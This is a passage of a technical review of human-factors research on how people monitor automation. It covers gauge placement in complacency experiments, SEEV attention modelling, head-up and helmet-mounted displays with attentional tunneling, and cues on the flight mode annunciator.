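In the original complacency experiment, the automated gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so people might have missed failures simply because of the gauges' position. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* by putting the gauges in the centre.

Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while the computer monitored the gauges. For six of them, the automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions (14 in 16) throughout. For the other six, its detection rate alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% (9 in 16). Each person completed four 30-minute sessions over two days, and as in the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

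People monitored the automation poorly when its reliability was constant but not when it varied, as they had with the gauges at the edge. Singh and colleagues found no sign that people traded one task off against another, or accuracy against speed. They concluded that putting the automated task in the centre cannot prevent these monitoring failures.

That conclusion holds if "prevent" means "eliminate". All twelve people had central gauges, and the six with variable automation monitored them well, so the gauges were usable in that position. Something about constant automation still made people worse at monitoring them.

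The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether the move helped a little. It had no group with the gauges at the edge, so estimating the effect of placement means comparing these twelve people with participants in earlier studies, who may have differed in other ways. Even a direct comparison would have needed more people. With two groups of six, a difference would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If people's detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a guess, that is a difference of 36 points. If moving the gauges had raised detection from 33% to 50%, the test would probably have missed it.

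Poor detection also does not show where people were looking. The study's abstract includes no eye-movement results, so the constant group may have ignored the central gauges or looked at them and missed the displaced pointer.

Moving the gauges to the centre may also not have reduced the effort of looking at them. In SEEV, effort is the distance from the current point of gaze, and people who are tracking a target by hand mostly look at the target. If the gauges and the tracking task simply swapped places, the distance between them stayed the same, and so did the effort of looking from one to the other. To reduce that effort, a designer has to put the indicator near the task people look at most, which may not be in the middle of the screen.

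Superimposing the gauges on the tracking task would solve that problem, and it is the only way to get them within the 3° that people can take in without an eye movement. The extra gain could be small, because response times in the phone-number experiment did not differ between numbers on top of the tracking display and numbers 7.5° away. But those numbers appeared suddenly, and people were expecting them. It is much easier to miss a change in the point around which a pointer wobbles, even when the pointer is directly under the target.

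### Moving a display for pilots

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* also did not find the expected benefit, although its conclusion was more hopeful. In a flight simulation, 11 rated pilots tracked a target, monitored aircraft systems and acquired targets, sometimes entirely by hand and sometimes with the computer handling target acquisition. When the computer took over, the target-acquisition display moved close to the systems-monitoring display, far from it, or to a neutral position.

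Automation helped the pilots track more accurately and respond faster to the monitoring task. The display's position did not produce the predicted benefit. The authors still argue for putting the displays close together, because only the near position benefited both performance and workload. They base this on the proximity compatibility principle, which recommends putting two sources close together when people have to combine their information.

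This is weak support, because an improvement can be statistically significant in one position and narrowly miss significance in another even when the two positions hardly differ. With 11 pilots, that could easily happen. The near position may still have helped the pilots, since such a small sample could also fail to reveal a real benefit.

The study also tested a different idea from the one behind the central gauges, because it put an automated display near another display with a similar function, and the pilots may not have been looking there most of the time. Its main results concern tracking, response times and workload, so they don't show whether pilots would have caught more automation failures.

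### Why a closer gauge may still go unwatched

SEEV can explain the result with the central gauges. Moving an indicator closer reduces the effort needed to look at it but doesn't change its expectancy, which is low because reliable automation gives people little reason to expect anything new. The indicator therefore starts with a low score, and moving it can raise that score only by the amount that effort had subtracted.

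The worked example from the account of SEEV suggests that moving an indicator closer may have only a small effect. Suppose the status display starts 15° from the flying display and the designer superimposes the two. On the MIDAS scale, the status display's effort falls from 0.17 to 0, and its attractiveness rises from 0.83 to 1.0. The flying task still scores 2.0 and the fuel task 1.2, so the status display's share of looks rises from 21% to 24%. Those shares are too high for real automated gauges, but the relative increase of about 15% is a reasonable guide. If detection rises in proportion to looks, someone who used to catch 33% of failures would now catch 38%. A study of twelve people has almost no chance of detecting that difference. The result with the central gauges is therefore consistent with this version of the model, and it is not evidence that effort doesn't matter.

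By contrast, the hybrid formula, which multiplies expectancy by value, predicts that the status display would go from 1% of looks to 12% with the same scores. An increase that large should have brought the constant group close to the variable group, even with six people in each. So if the central position did save people a 15° eye movement, the result counts against the hybrid formula, at least with these scores.

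Another experiment on the gauge task suggests that changing what people expect works better than changing where they look. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), the computer temporarily handed the automated task back to the person, either at a point set by a model or depending on how well the person was performing. Both methods improved monitoring of the automation. Handing the task back leaves the distance between displays unchanged, but it makes people deal with malfunctions themselves, which probably reminds them that malfunctions happen.

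Expectancy isn't a complete explanation, though. It predicts that people will watch an unreliable automated system more closely than a reliable one, but in the early gauge experiments, people whose automation always missed seven faults in 16 did no better than people whose automation missed two. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports that 96 people supervising several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, spread their gaze evenly over them. Perhaps people form one impression of the whole system and apply it to every display. Whatever the reason, a modeller can't simply use each display's failure rate as its expectancy.

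People may also look at a nearby gauge without taking in what it shows. If the gauges lie between the tracking window and the fuel display, people's eyes will constantly cross them, and an eye tracker may count some of those crossings as looks. Because the pointer wobbles all the time, someone looking that briefly could easily miss a shift in the point it wobbles around.

### Telling the explanations apart

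The studies may have been too small, as the detection figures suggest. Or the screen may have been too small for placement to matter much. On a 14-inch monitor seen from 60 cm, the corners are about 17° from the centre, so people could reach every gauge with a single eye movement, and moving one closer would have saved them little effort. These explanations lead to different predictions for a short move within one screen and for a long move that spares people a head movement, such as one from 45° to 15°.

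| Explanation | Short move: looks | Short move: failures caught | Long move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low expectancy outweighs distance | Hardly change | Hardly change | Hardly any change in either |
| People look without noticing | Increase | Hardly change | Looks increase, detection hardly changes |
| The studies were too small | Increase slightly | Increase slightly | Both increase |
| One screen leaves little effort to save | Hardly change | Hardly change | Both increase |

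A useful experiment would therefore record eye movements and include both kinds of move, keeping the automation and gauges the same in every position. It would also need many more people than the earlier experiments. If detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, finding a 15-point improvement takes about 29 people per group, and finding the five-point improvement in the worked example takes about 250. Testing each person with the gauges in more than one position would reduce those numbers, but people who catch a failure in one position may watch more carefully in the next.

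Some evidence suggests that distance matters even within one screen. The students in Delft matched their looks to the dials' bandwidths better when the fastest dials were in the middle of the panel. But those dials were always moving and the students had no other task, so a few degrees might make little difference to someone who is busy flying and whose gauges rarely show anything new.

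## Head-up and helmet-mounted displays

A head-up display (HUD) overlays flight information on the pilot's view through the windshield, so the pilot can read it without looking down. A projector casts the symbols onto a *combiner*, a sheet of glass between the pilot and the windshield. The combiner reflects the symbols towards the pilot and lets through light from outside, so the pilot sees bright lines and digits, usually green, on top of the sky and the runway. The optics also *collimate* the image, making its light rays parallel like those from a distant object, so the eye focuses on the symbols as if they were far away.

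Without a HUD, a pilot who wants to check the airspeed while watching the runway has to look down at the panel, perhaps turn the head, refocus from the far distance to about a metre, and then look back up and refocus. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, measured about 24° between the view ahead and the main attitude instrument in one flight simulator, which is roughly the angle at which people start to turn their heads. A HUD removes nearly all of this effort while the pilot is looking ahead, but only for the information it displays. A helmet-mounted display works in a similar way but moves with the head, so its symbols stay in view when the pilot looks to the side.

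HUD symbols differ in how they move. A *fixed* symbol, such as a digital airspeed readout, stays in one place on the glass. A *conformal* symbol, such as an outline drawn over the real runway, moves across the glass with the object it represents. *Scene-linked* symbols look like parts of the outside world. Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997), in *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance*, include in this group outlines of real objects, imaginary objects such as virtual traffic lights on a taxiway, and instruments drawn as billboards beside the runway. A billboard has no real counterpart, but it grows and slides past as the aircraft approaches, as a real one would.

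### The aircraft on the runway

The best-known evidence of a problem with HUDs comes from a Boeing 727 simulator study, *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980). Eight airline pilots flew 18 approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments, in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. They held the flight path more accurately with the HUD in every condition. But when an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the HUD.

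Two misses among eight pilots are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 65%, and Fischer and colleagues did not test the difference statistically. In a similar 1985 experiment by Weintraub, Haines and Randle, six of eight pilots using a HUD failed to see a jet on the runway, according to Sanford, Foyle and colleagues (1993) in *Head-Up Displays*.

Roscoe offered an early explanation for why people neglect the scene behind HUD symbols. He argued in the 1980s that the symbols pull the eye's focus inwards, which would blur the outside world. Sanford and colleagues cite later measurements that found no such shift. They also point out that people neglect the scene even when it appears with the symbols on an ordinary computer monitor, at the same distance from the eye.

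The early comparisons were also weak because they usually set modern, integrated graphics on a HUD against old-fashioned round dials on a panel, so format and focusing distance changed along with position. To avoid this, Long gave 32 pilots the same symbols at the same optical distance, either over the outside view or about 13° below it. Half the pilots had conformal symbols and half had non-conformal ones. On the last of 36 approaches, the aircraft came out of cloud and a wide-body jet taxied onto the runway in plain view. The pilots were slower to abandon the landing when their symbols were head-up.

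The result was moderately strong (*p* < 0.04), and Long had to leave out seven pilots. One had taken part in a similar experiment and wasn't surprised by the jet. The other six saw it but waited to find out whether it would take off in time. Still, the experiment shows that position alone can delay a response to an unexpected event. Yet all 16 pilots with conformal symbols preferred the head-up position, as did 11 of the other 16.

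### Why people miss what is behind the symbols

A pilot can look at HUD symbols and the runway at the same time if they lie in the same direction, but attending to both is harder. One theory of attention holds that the visual system first groups things that share a colour or move together, and that people then attend to one group at a time. HUD symbols are all one colour and stay still on the glass, while the world behind them has many colours and moves past, so the two easily form separate groups.

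McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, tested whether switching attention between a head-up display (HUD) and the runway delays responses. Twenty students watched a simulated approach. A three-letter cue on either the HUD or the runway indicated where to look for a target, either a stop sign or a diamond, and the students pressed a key to identify it. When the target was on the runway, they responded 148 milliseconds later if the cue had been on the HUD than if it had been on the runway. Switching from the runway to the HUD delayed responses by 63 milliseconds. The researchers kept the distances between the symbols about equal, so longer eye movements probably don't explain the delays.

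The students could also ignore the layer they weren't using. Each layer always contained a stop sign or a diamond. A mismatch between the symbols in the two layers slowed responses by 33 milliseconds when the students had to switch layers, but made no difference when the cue and the target were in the same layer.

These delays are much too short to explain the result in the 727 simulator, where the HUD added about 2.4 seconds, 16 times the delay from one switch from HUD to runway. McCann and colleagues expected switching to take longer in a real cockpit, because their students had nothing to fly and knew that they would often have to switch. But a pilot who takes several extra seconds to respond, or never responds, has more likely gone too long without switching. Researchers call this *attentional tunneling*, which means staying on one display, cue or task so long that one misses other important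 events.

*Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology* (Foyle, Dowell and Hooey, 2001) supports that account with a surprising finding about distance. In the study, 32 men steered a simulated aircraft along a winding trail of pyramids while holding an altitude of 100 feet in turbulence. A digital altitude readout helped them hold their altitude wherever it was on the screen, but they followed the trail less accurately when the readout lay directly over it than when the readout was 7.7° or 15.4° away. The evidence that a readout over the trail made path-following worse than having no readout was weaker (*p* = 0.08, two-sided). Sanford and colleagues had earlier found a clear loss against that baseline with 14 people, again only when the readout was close to the trail.

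This result complicates the idea of superimposing a gauge for an automated system on a manual task to save people an eye movement. In SEEV, a shorter distance can only help, because it reduces effort. Foyle and colleagues suggest that having to move their eyes may make people aware of what they are attending to, so that they remember to switch back. Nobody had tested that explanation directly, but given the result, a separation of about 8° may be safer than none, and it is still small enough that people don't have to turn their heads.

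### Symbols that belong to the scene

If people see the HUD as separate from the world because it moves separately, symbols that move with the world should reduce the problem. Shelden and colleagues tested this with 14 men on the same kind of trail. They compared scene-linked altitude readouts, placed along the ground like road signs, with readouts fixed on the screen and with no readout. Both kinds of readout improved altitude control equally. Compared with having no readout, the men followed the trail slightly worse with the fixed readouts (*p* = 0.055) and better with the scene-linked ones.

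In a second experiment, Shelden and colleagues tested whether the extra signs had helped only by making the trail easier to see. They gave three groups of ten men dials that never moved, dials that showed compass heading, or dials that showed altitude. Only the altitude dials improved path-following, so the benefit depended on people using the information. Levy, Foyle and McCann (1998), in *Performance Benefits with Scene-Linked HUD Symbology*, then moved the dials up to 150 feet to the side of the trail. The benefit remained, so it probably did not come from a better-marked trail or shorter eye movements.

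Levy and colleagues favour the explanation that scene-linked symbols join the same perceptual group as the world. They also allow that people may have combined the two tasks, correcting height and direction with a single joystick movement. That would help with flying but not with noticing obstacles.

A similar advantage appeared in taxiing. Foyle, Hooey and colleagues, in *HUD Symbology for Surface Operations*, compared symbols that showed pilots which way to steer with symbols that marked the route in the outside scene. With the route symbols, pilots taxied faster, stayed closer to the centreline and knew more about their surroundings. The steering commands seem to have held pilots' attention on the HUD.

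All of these experiments measured performance on tasks people knew they had to do. Long's runway experiment was a harder test of conformal symbols, and they didn't remove the delay in responding to the jet. The delay was about the same for both symbol types, although the comparison is weak because each group had so few pilots. One possible reason is that a drawn runway outline, which moves with the runway, may direct attention to the runway's edges and position but has no connection with a jet that taxies in from the side.

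### Two summaries that disagree

Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that had shown equivalent information head-up and head-down. The HUD helped with most tasks. It gave no advantage for holding a flight path in cruise or for detecting events on final approach, where it made detection worse only when the events were entirely unexpected. Conformal symbols did better overall than non-conformal ones.

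A HUD can help pilots detect expected events during cruise flight. In the two experiments in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998), pilots watched for other aircraft while following changes in their commanded heading, speed and altitude. In the second experiment, which matched the contrast of the two displays, pilots detected both the aircraft and the commanded changes better with the HUD. But they knew what to look for, and in the first experiment each pilot had 72 chances to spot an aircraft, whereas Long's pilots met one jet after 35 approaches without one.

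The first experiment also showed that low contrast can cancel the benefit of a shorter distance. The head-down symbols had contrast ratios of at least 80 to 1 against black, while the head-up symbols had ratios below 1.4 to 1 against a clear sky and ground. Pilots detected the commanded changes better head-down, although they detected the aircraft better with the HUD. In SEEV terms, moving the symbols up reduced both effort and salience.

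Results for unexpected events were different in the 25 simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled to test N-SEEV. Each study presented an event such as an engine failure or an obstructed runway, and described it well enough to show where it appeared and how surprising it was. Wickens and colleagues divided the total misses across studies by the total events, so large studies counted for more than small ones. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the method with two imaginary studies. If pilots miss 1 of 5 events in one and 30 of 50 in the other, the pooled miss rate is 31 of 55, or 56%.

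The next table gives the pooled miss rates. "First" means the first or only unexpected event a pilot encountered, and "later" means any after that. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the reported chi-square tests.

| Events | With HUD | Without HUD | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 31% | +8 | 0 to +16 |
| Outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% | +9 | +1 to +17 |
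| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% | −5 | −20 to +10 |
| First | 37% | 48% | −11 | −27 to +5 |
| Later | 40% | 28% | +12 | +2 to +22 |

The higher miss rate for outside events agrees with Fischer and colleagues. The last two rows seem to contradict Fadden and colleagues, who found worse performance with the HUD only for total surprises. Here, performance is clearly worse with the HUD for later events, while the difference for first events favours the HUD but is not significant.

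Much of the contradiction probably comes from the comparison group. Several studies without a HUD put a tunnel display, or highway-in-the-sky, on the instrument panel, which kept pilots looking down. No study combined a tunnel display with a HUD, so it could raise the miss rate only in the group without one. Pilots missed 55% of first events outside the aircraft with the tunnel display and 33% without it. If those rates applied to every first event, about two thirds of the observations without a HUD would have to come from pilots with tunnel displays to produce the 48% miss rate in the table. This estimate is rough, but it shows how the confound could reverse the apparent effect of the HUD.

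Pooling also brings in other differences between studies. The HUD data came from only six studies, and Hooey and colleagues warn that these may have used more experienced pilots, which would make HUDs look safer. Fadden and colleagues have the better method for the narrower question of what happens when a designer moves information head-up, because they compared head-up and head-down displays of the same information. Long's experiment, which made this comparison under close control, also found a disadvantage for HUDs on a first event. The 37% versus 48% result is therefore weak evidence that HUDs are harmless when pilots are truly surprised.

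The disadvantage for later events deserves more weight. Pilots did not expect these events the way they expected traffic in cruise flight. A pilot might have met one system failure and then, much later, a failure of a different system. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which events count as expected. The interval for later events is probably too narrow, though, because one pilot could contribute several events and the test treats them all as independent.

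The location of the event mattered too. Across conditions with and without HUDs, pilots missed 50% of first events outside the aircraft but only 23% of later ones. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both first and later events. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect occasional warnings on the panel from their real flying, so the first one in a simulator surprises them less. Pilots who had already met one unexpected event were no better at noticing another on the panel, which is the more worrying result for automated indicators because they are usually inside the cockpit.

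Hooey and colleagues propose that airlines require one pilot to look outside while the other flies with a HUD. Many of the pooled studies tested one pilot alone, so a crew of two may miss fewer events than these figures imply.

### Aiming with the head

Pilots can use a helmet display to point at things, which can give them another task. Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, tested 18 military pilots in a fixed simulator surrounded by a projection dome. The pilots flew in featureless grey cloud and used a joystick to keep a projected horizon line level while disturbances rolled the aircraft. In some runs they also had to keep a wandering cross inside a circle that moved with their heads. The circle was either 30° wide, the full width of the simulated helmet display, or 1.5° wide, about the size that weapon aiming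 requires.

Head aiming made the pilots worse at keeping the wings level. They also pushed the stick the wrong way more often, averaging 2.8 such errors a minute without aiming, 3.9 with the large circle and 4.9 with the small one. Keeping the cross inside the large circle was so easy that the pilots succeeded essentially all the time, but it still affected their flying.

Halfway through each run, the aircraft began to roll steadily to one side, too gently for a pilot in a real aircraft to feel it. Pilots let the roll reach an average of 11.4° when they were not aiming and 17.9° when aiming with the small circle. The average with the large circle was 14.3°, which did not differ significantly from either. During this phase, six of the 18 pilots corrected the wrong way at least once when not aiming, compared with 11 with the large circle and 14 with the small one.

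Van der Burg and colleagues interpret all these results as attentional tunneling. The slower response to the steady roll fits that interpretation well, but the wrong-way corrections fit it less well, because a pilot who has not noticed a roll does not correct it. As Van der Burg and colleagues note, pilots may instead have confused two movements, since the head had to follow the cross while the hand had to oppose the roll. The experiment also had no head-down condition, so it shows that an aiming task impairs performance, but not whether the helmet display itself does.

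In half the runs, the display also contained about 54 extra crosses that looked much like the target. The pilots found this clutter irritating, especially while aiming, but it had no significant effect on flying or aiming, probably because they already knew which cross to follow and it moved differently from the rest. Wickens and Ververs had found that clutter impaired detection of both other aircraft and changes in the symbols. Their pilots had to detect something new, which is closer to what a supervisor of automation has to do. Dimming the less important symbols reduced the impairment in detecting aircraft, so designers who have to add symbols to a HUD can limit some of the harm this way.

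### Brightness and alerts

Brightness creates a similar conflict between the symbols and the scene. Miles and Rosas (2023), in *Change Detection in Head-Up Displays (HUDs) and Twilight Environments*, showed 42 students pictures of a twilight sky with HUD symbols on top. Two versions of each picture alternated with a brief blank between them, and the students had to find the difference. With bright symbols, they found 54% of the changes in the symbols and 63% of those in the scene. With dim symbols, they found 48% and 69%.

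Miles and Rosas tested a display that brightened only the symbols against the bright sky and dimmed those against the dark ground. Students found 45% of the changes in the symbols and 66% of those in the scene, which was slightly worse overall than with either uniform setting. Uneven brightness may make it harder to see the symbols as one group. The students viewed static pictures on their own computers, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to performance in a cockpit. The trade-off between noticing changes in the symbols and noticing them in the scene is more credible, because earlier work with HUDs had also found it.

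Pilots also have to notice alerts that the HUD doesn't show, or shows without the usual colours. *Pilots’ Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared how 12 experienced pilots responded to three alerts in an Airbus A320 simulator.

| Alert | Response with HUD | Response with panel display |
|---|---|---|
| Wind shear | 3.56 s | 3.61 s |
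| Engine fire | 3.98 s | 3.57 s |
| Landing gear fault | 5.42 s | 4.69 s |

The wind shear warning appeared on the HUD with flashing and special symbols instead of the usual red, accompanied by a sound. Pilots responded to it about as fast with the HUD as with the panel display. For the fire and the gear fault, they had to turn to a separate alert page, and they were 0.4 and 0.7 seconds slower, respectively, with the HUD. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to head movement and the time needed to redirect attention. With the panel display, the pilots' eyes were already closer to the alert page and to the master warning and caution lights.

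The order of testing weakens the comparison. Every pilot used the panel display in the morning and the HUD in the afternoon, so fatigue could have lengthened the delays and practice could have shortened them. In a gear fault, a delay of under a second would matter little compared with a missed alert. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hofer and colleagues in which 12 pilots with a HUD missed 9 of 36 alerts during approach and landing.

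### Automation status on a HUD

Very few of these studies used a display that showed the status of an automated system. Long's HUD showed flight path and airspeed, the trail experiments showed altitude, and the helmet experiment showed a horizon and an aiming circle. The events in the pooled HUD data all happened outside the aircraft or in the cockpit away from the HUD, so the miss rates describe what pilots overlook while using a HUD. They don't indicate how well pilots would notice a change on the HUD itself.

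Some experiments did involve automation. *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display* examined the HUD's role when pilots took over from the autopilot. Eight 727 pilots flew approaches both manually and with the autopilot coupled to the guidance signal. All but one kept looking ahead through the HUD after descending below the cloud. This is useful at a handover, when the pilot needs both the runway and the flight data, but it doesn't show whether the pilot would have noticed the autopilot changing mode or disconnecting.

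In the A320 experiment, automation did most of the flying in the wind shear and gear fault scenarios. The HUD significantly reduced pilots' reported workload only in the engine fire scenario, when they had to fly by hand. This makes sense, because a HUD mainly saves pilots from looking back and forth between the outside view and data they constantly need. Someone supervising an autopilot needs that data less urgently and looks back and forth less often, so a HUD saves them less effort.

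The closest evidence on whether pilots notice a change in status comes from Wickens and Ververs's experiments. The commanded headings, speeds and altitudes were small digital values that changed from time to time, much as the name of an autopilot mode does. Pilots detected these changes better on a head-up display than on a head-down one when the two had equal contrast. But they expected a change at least every half-minute or so, had to act on each one, and weren't relying on automation to act for them. An autopilot mode may stay the same for much longer, and the pilot may have no reason to check it.

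Long's results for airspeed, which was also a fixed digital readout, are less encouraging. Once the runway came into view, pilots held their speed less accurately when the readout was head-up than when it was 13° lower. If pilots can neglect a number they are controlling, they could easily neglect a mode label in the same position. A designer cannot readily make such a label conformal, because an autopilot mode has no location in the outside world. The label could appear on a virtual billboard beside the runway, but Shelden and colleagues found a benefit only when the scene-linked dials helped people with what they were already doing. To find out whether a HUD helps pilots monitor automation, researchers would have to change a mode label once without warning and compare how many pilots notice the change on the HUD with how many notice it on the panel.

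## Integrated displays and automation status shown beside the data

A mode label on a HUD or a gauge in the centre of the screen still takes a separate look. Designers can reduce the number of looks by merging several readings into one object or pattern, which makes each check quicker because one look covers them all. They can also put the automation's status on or beside the value it controls, so that a pilot who is checking the airspeed for another reason also sees whether the autopilot is holding it.

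### What belongs together

Wickens and Carswell's proximity compatibility principle recommends displaying values close together when people have to combine them, but advises against it when they need one value on its own, because the neighbouring values interfere with reading it. Two values also count as close if they share a colour or form parts of one shape.

A pilot has to combine several flight parameters to judge how near the aircraft is to a stall. A single shape that depends on all of them could make the danger visible at once, but it is harder to extract a single number from the shape, such as the airspeed a pilot has to tell a controller.

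In Stark's 2004 dissertation at Old Dominion University, sixteen commercial pilots flew simulated instrument approaches using displays that integrated information to a high or low degree. They kept to the flight path better with the more integrated display, but the less integrated one helped them perform better on a task that required focused attention.

Supervising automation involves both comparing readings and checking individual ones. A pilot may have to compare several readings to notice that an engine is unhealthy, but needs to know which reading has changed to work out what is wrong. An integrated display may therefore speed up detection but slow down diagnosis.

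### Merging the gauges

NASA's Engine Monitoring and Control System display, or E-MACS, is meant to make engine trouble easier to see. It shows graphically what performance the engines can deliver, what they are delivering now, and how the condition of their components compares with normal. With that last comparison, pilots don't have to remember what each reading should be. In *A simulation evaluation of the engine monitoring and control system display*, 16 pilots tried E-MACS and a conventional electronic engine display, and substantially preferred E-MACS.

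However, people's preferences are a poor guide to what they will notice. Most of the pilots in Long's runway experiment preferred the head-up position, even though it delayed their response to the jet. Similarly, a preference for E-MACS doesn't show whether an integrated display would help people whose automation has been reliable for a long time. Singh and colleagues found that central placement was not enough in that situation.

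In the gauge task, merging the four gauges into one picture could let a person check more often without spending more time on it. To estimate the gain roughly, suppose each gauge takes 0.3 seconds to read, so a full check takes 1.2 seconds. Checking every 30 seconds would then take 4% of the person's time and catch about a third of the ten-second failures. If the merged picture takes 0.3 seconds to read, the person could check it every 7.5 seconds in the same 4% of their time, which is often enough to catch every failure.

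But the person may not spend the saved time on the gauges. Someone who still checks every 30 seconds and gives the extra 0.9 seconds to the tracking task will catch only a third of the failures. Low expectancy would affect the merged picture as much as it affects central gauges.

Merging might help more by making a failure easier to recognise. If the four readings set the corners of a diamond that is symmetrical when the system is working normally, a lopsided diamond could be easier to spot than a pointer wobbling around the wrong place, perhaps even in peripheral vision. However, the diamond would wobble too if its corners followed the pointers. The designer could steady it by averaging each reading over a few seconds, but this would delay the first sign of a fault.

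### The flight mode annunciator

Airline pilots need to relate what the aircraft is doing to what its automation is set to do. The *primary flight display*, a screen in front of each pilot, shows airspeed, attitude, altitude and heading. The flight mode annunciator runs along the top of this display. On a Boeing 777, it has three columns, for the autothrottle, roll and pitch modes, and a field for autopilot status. Each contains a short text label.

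The labels that tell a pilot what is controlling the airspeed are not next to the airspeed. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) describes how the pilot has to read them. The pilot starts with the autothrottle column, where SPD means that the autothrottle is controlling the speed. HOLD or THR means that the autothrottle is engaged but is not controlling the speed, so the pilot has to read the pitch column. FLCH SPD or VNAV SPD there means that the autopilot is controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose, but only if the autopilot is engaged, so the pilot also has to check the status field.

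Mistakes about modes can be fatal. In 2013, a Boeing 777 on a visual approach to San Francisco in clear weather hit the sea wall short of the runway. The crew had missed or misinterpreted several mode changes that their own actions had led to.

Studies of pilots' monitoring suggest that such lapses are common. According to Li and colleagues, Björklund and colleagues found that crews never visually verified almost 40% of mode changes. Li and colleagues also cite several studies, including Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001), that found pilots monitored modes unreliably, especially when the automation changed mode by itself.

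Yet pilots look at the annunciator often. In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, Dill and Young tracked the eyes of ten two-pilot airline crews during more than 230 approaches in a NASA simulator that resembles a Boeing 787. On average, at least one pilot was looking at the annunciator for about 12% of the flight. The pilot flying looked at it every 9.5 seconds and the pilot monitoring every 4.1 seconds, usually for less than three seconds at a time. That is far more often than people seem to have looked at the automated gauges in the complacency experiments.

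However, the crews looked at the annunciator slightly less between five seconds before an autopilot mode change and five seconds after it than they did at other times. Dill and Young conclude that pilots were probably not seeing the changes happen. The comparison is a little imprecise because it combines the seconds after a change with the seconds before it, when pilots may have had no reason to look. But if the changes had strongly attracted the pilots' eyes, average looking over the ten seconds should still have risen.

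Even if a mode change doesn't attract the pilots' eyes, they should soon see the new label during their routine looks. If those looks were random and independent, there would be about a 30% chance that the monitoring pilot didn't look in the five seconds after a change, and about a 17% chance that neither pilot did. But to recognise the label as new, a pilot has to remember the old one, as Dill and Young point out. The 777 highlights a new mode for only ten seconds, so a pilot who looks later has to rely on memory.

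The annunciator is on the same screen as the airspeed and altitude, which pilots look at every few seconds, so distance is unlikely to be its main problem. But nothing on the screen connects a label with the value it concerns, and pilots have to rely on memory and training to match them.

### A border around the controlled value

Li and colleagues tested a display that kept the annunciator but added a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading when the automation was controlling it.

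The SEEV model suggests why this might work better than moving the annunciator. In the earlier worked example, a separate status display got 16% of the looks. If the status becomes part of the flying display, only two sources remain. With the same scores, the flying display gets 2.0/3.2, or 63% of the looks, and the status is in view during all of them. The hybrid formula gives 74%. Both formulas predict a large gain without taking any looks away from the flying task. But they only predict how often the border will be in view, and a pilot can read the airspeed without noticing whether there is a border around it.

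Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience watched a simulated Boeing 777 approach to Gatwick airport with the standard display and with the borders. The researchers had added the borders to a recording of the standard display, so nothing else differed. Participants had to call out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every change on the annunciator. The recording contained mode changes that pilots would not expect on a normal approach. For example, the autopilot disengaged, the roll and pitch modes changed, and the autothrottle turned off.

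| Average per person | Standard display | Green borders |
|---|---|---|
| Mode changes called out | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Length of a fixation | 0.46 s | 0.39 s |
| Number of fixations | 73.6 | 81.9 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 58 | 51 |

The callouts are the most important result, because they measure what people noticed. Six labels changed during the recording. If each counted as one change, people missed about 42% of the changes with the standard display and 20% with the borders. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 callouts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.023, but its own test statistic implies one well below 0.001.)

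The conditions favoured the borders, though. Calling out speed and altitude kept participants' eyes on the values where the borders appeared. Pilots often look at those values in real flight too, but perhaps less regularly when the autopilot is on and they don't have to make callouts. The participants also didn't have to fly the aircraft, and they knew they had to report mode changes. Each of them watched the same changes twice, so they had some idea of what was coming the second time.

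The experiment also can't separate the effects of position and salience. A border that appears around a number is larger and more noticeable than a few letters that change at the top of the screen. To find out whether placing the border around the airspeed matters, researchers would have to compare it with an equally conspicuous border around the label.

A border shows which value the automation is controlling, but not how. If the autopilot takes over speed control from the autothrottle, it holds the speed by pitching the nose up or down, so the aircraft may climb or descend. The airspeed would keep its border, and the pilot would still have to read the labels to know how the speed is being controlled.

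Pilots may also find it harder to notice a border disappearing than one appearing. The border disappears when the automation stops controlling the airspeed, which is probably the change pilots most need to know about. In MIDAS, a change that doesn't increase brightness gets the lowest salience score. A designer could instead mark the values that the automation is *not* controlling, but a pilot flying by hand would then see markers around every value.

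A border around a value lets the pilot see the automation's status and the data in one look, which a separate status light does not. If the airspeed is falling towards a dangerous value and has a border around it, the pilot can see that the automation is supposed to be controlling the speed and is failing. If it has no border, the pilot can see that nothing is controlling the speed. Both judgements combine status with data, so the proximity compatibility principle recommends showing the two close together.

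By the same principle, the borders might also make single values harder to read. Results for the speed and altitude callouts could have shown whether they do, but Li and colleagues report results only for the mode callouts. They do warn that a prominent border could distract pilots from less conspicuous information.

### Shorter and more frequent fixations

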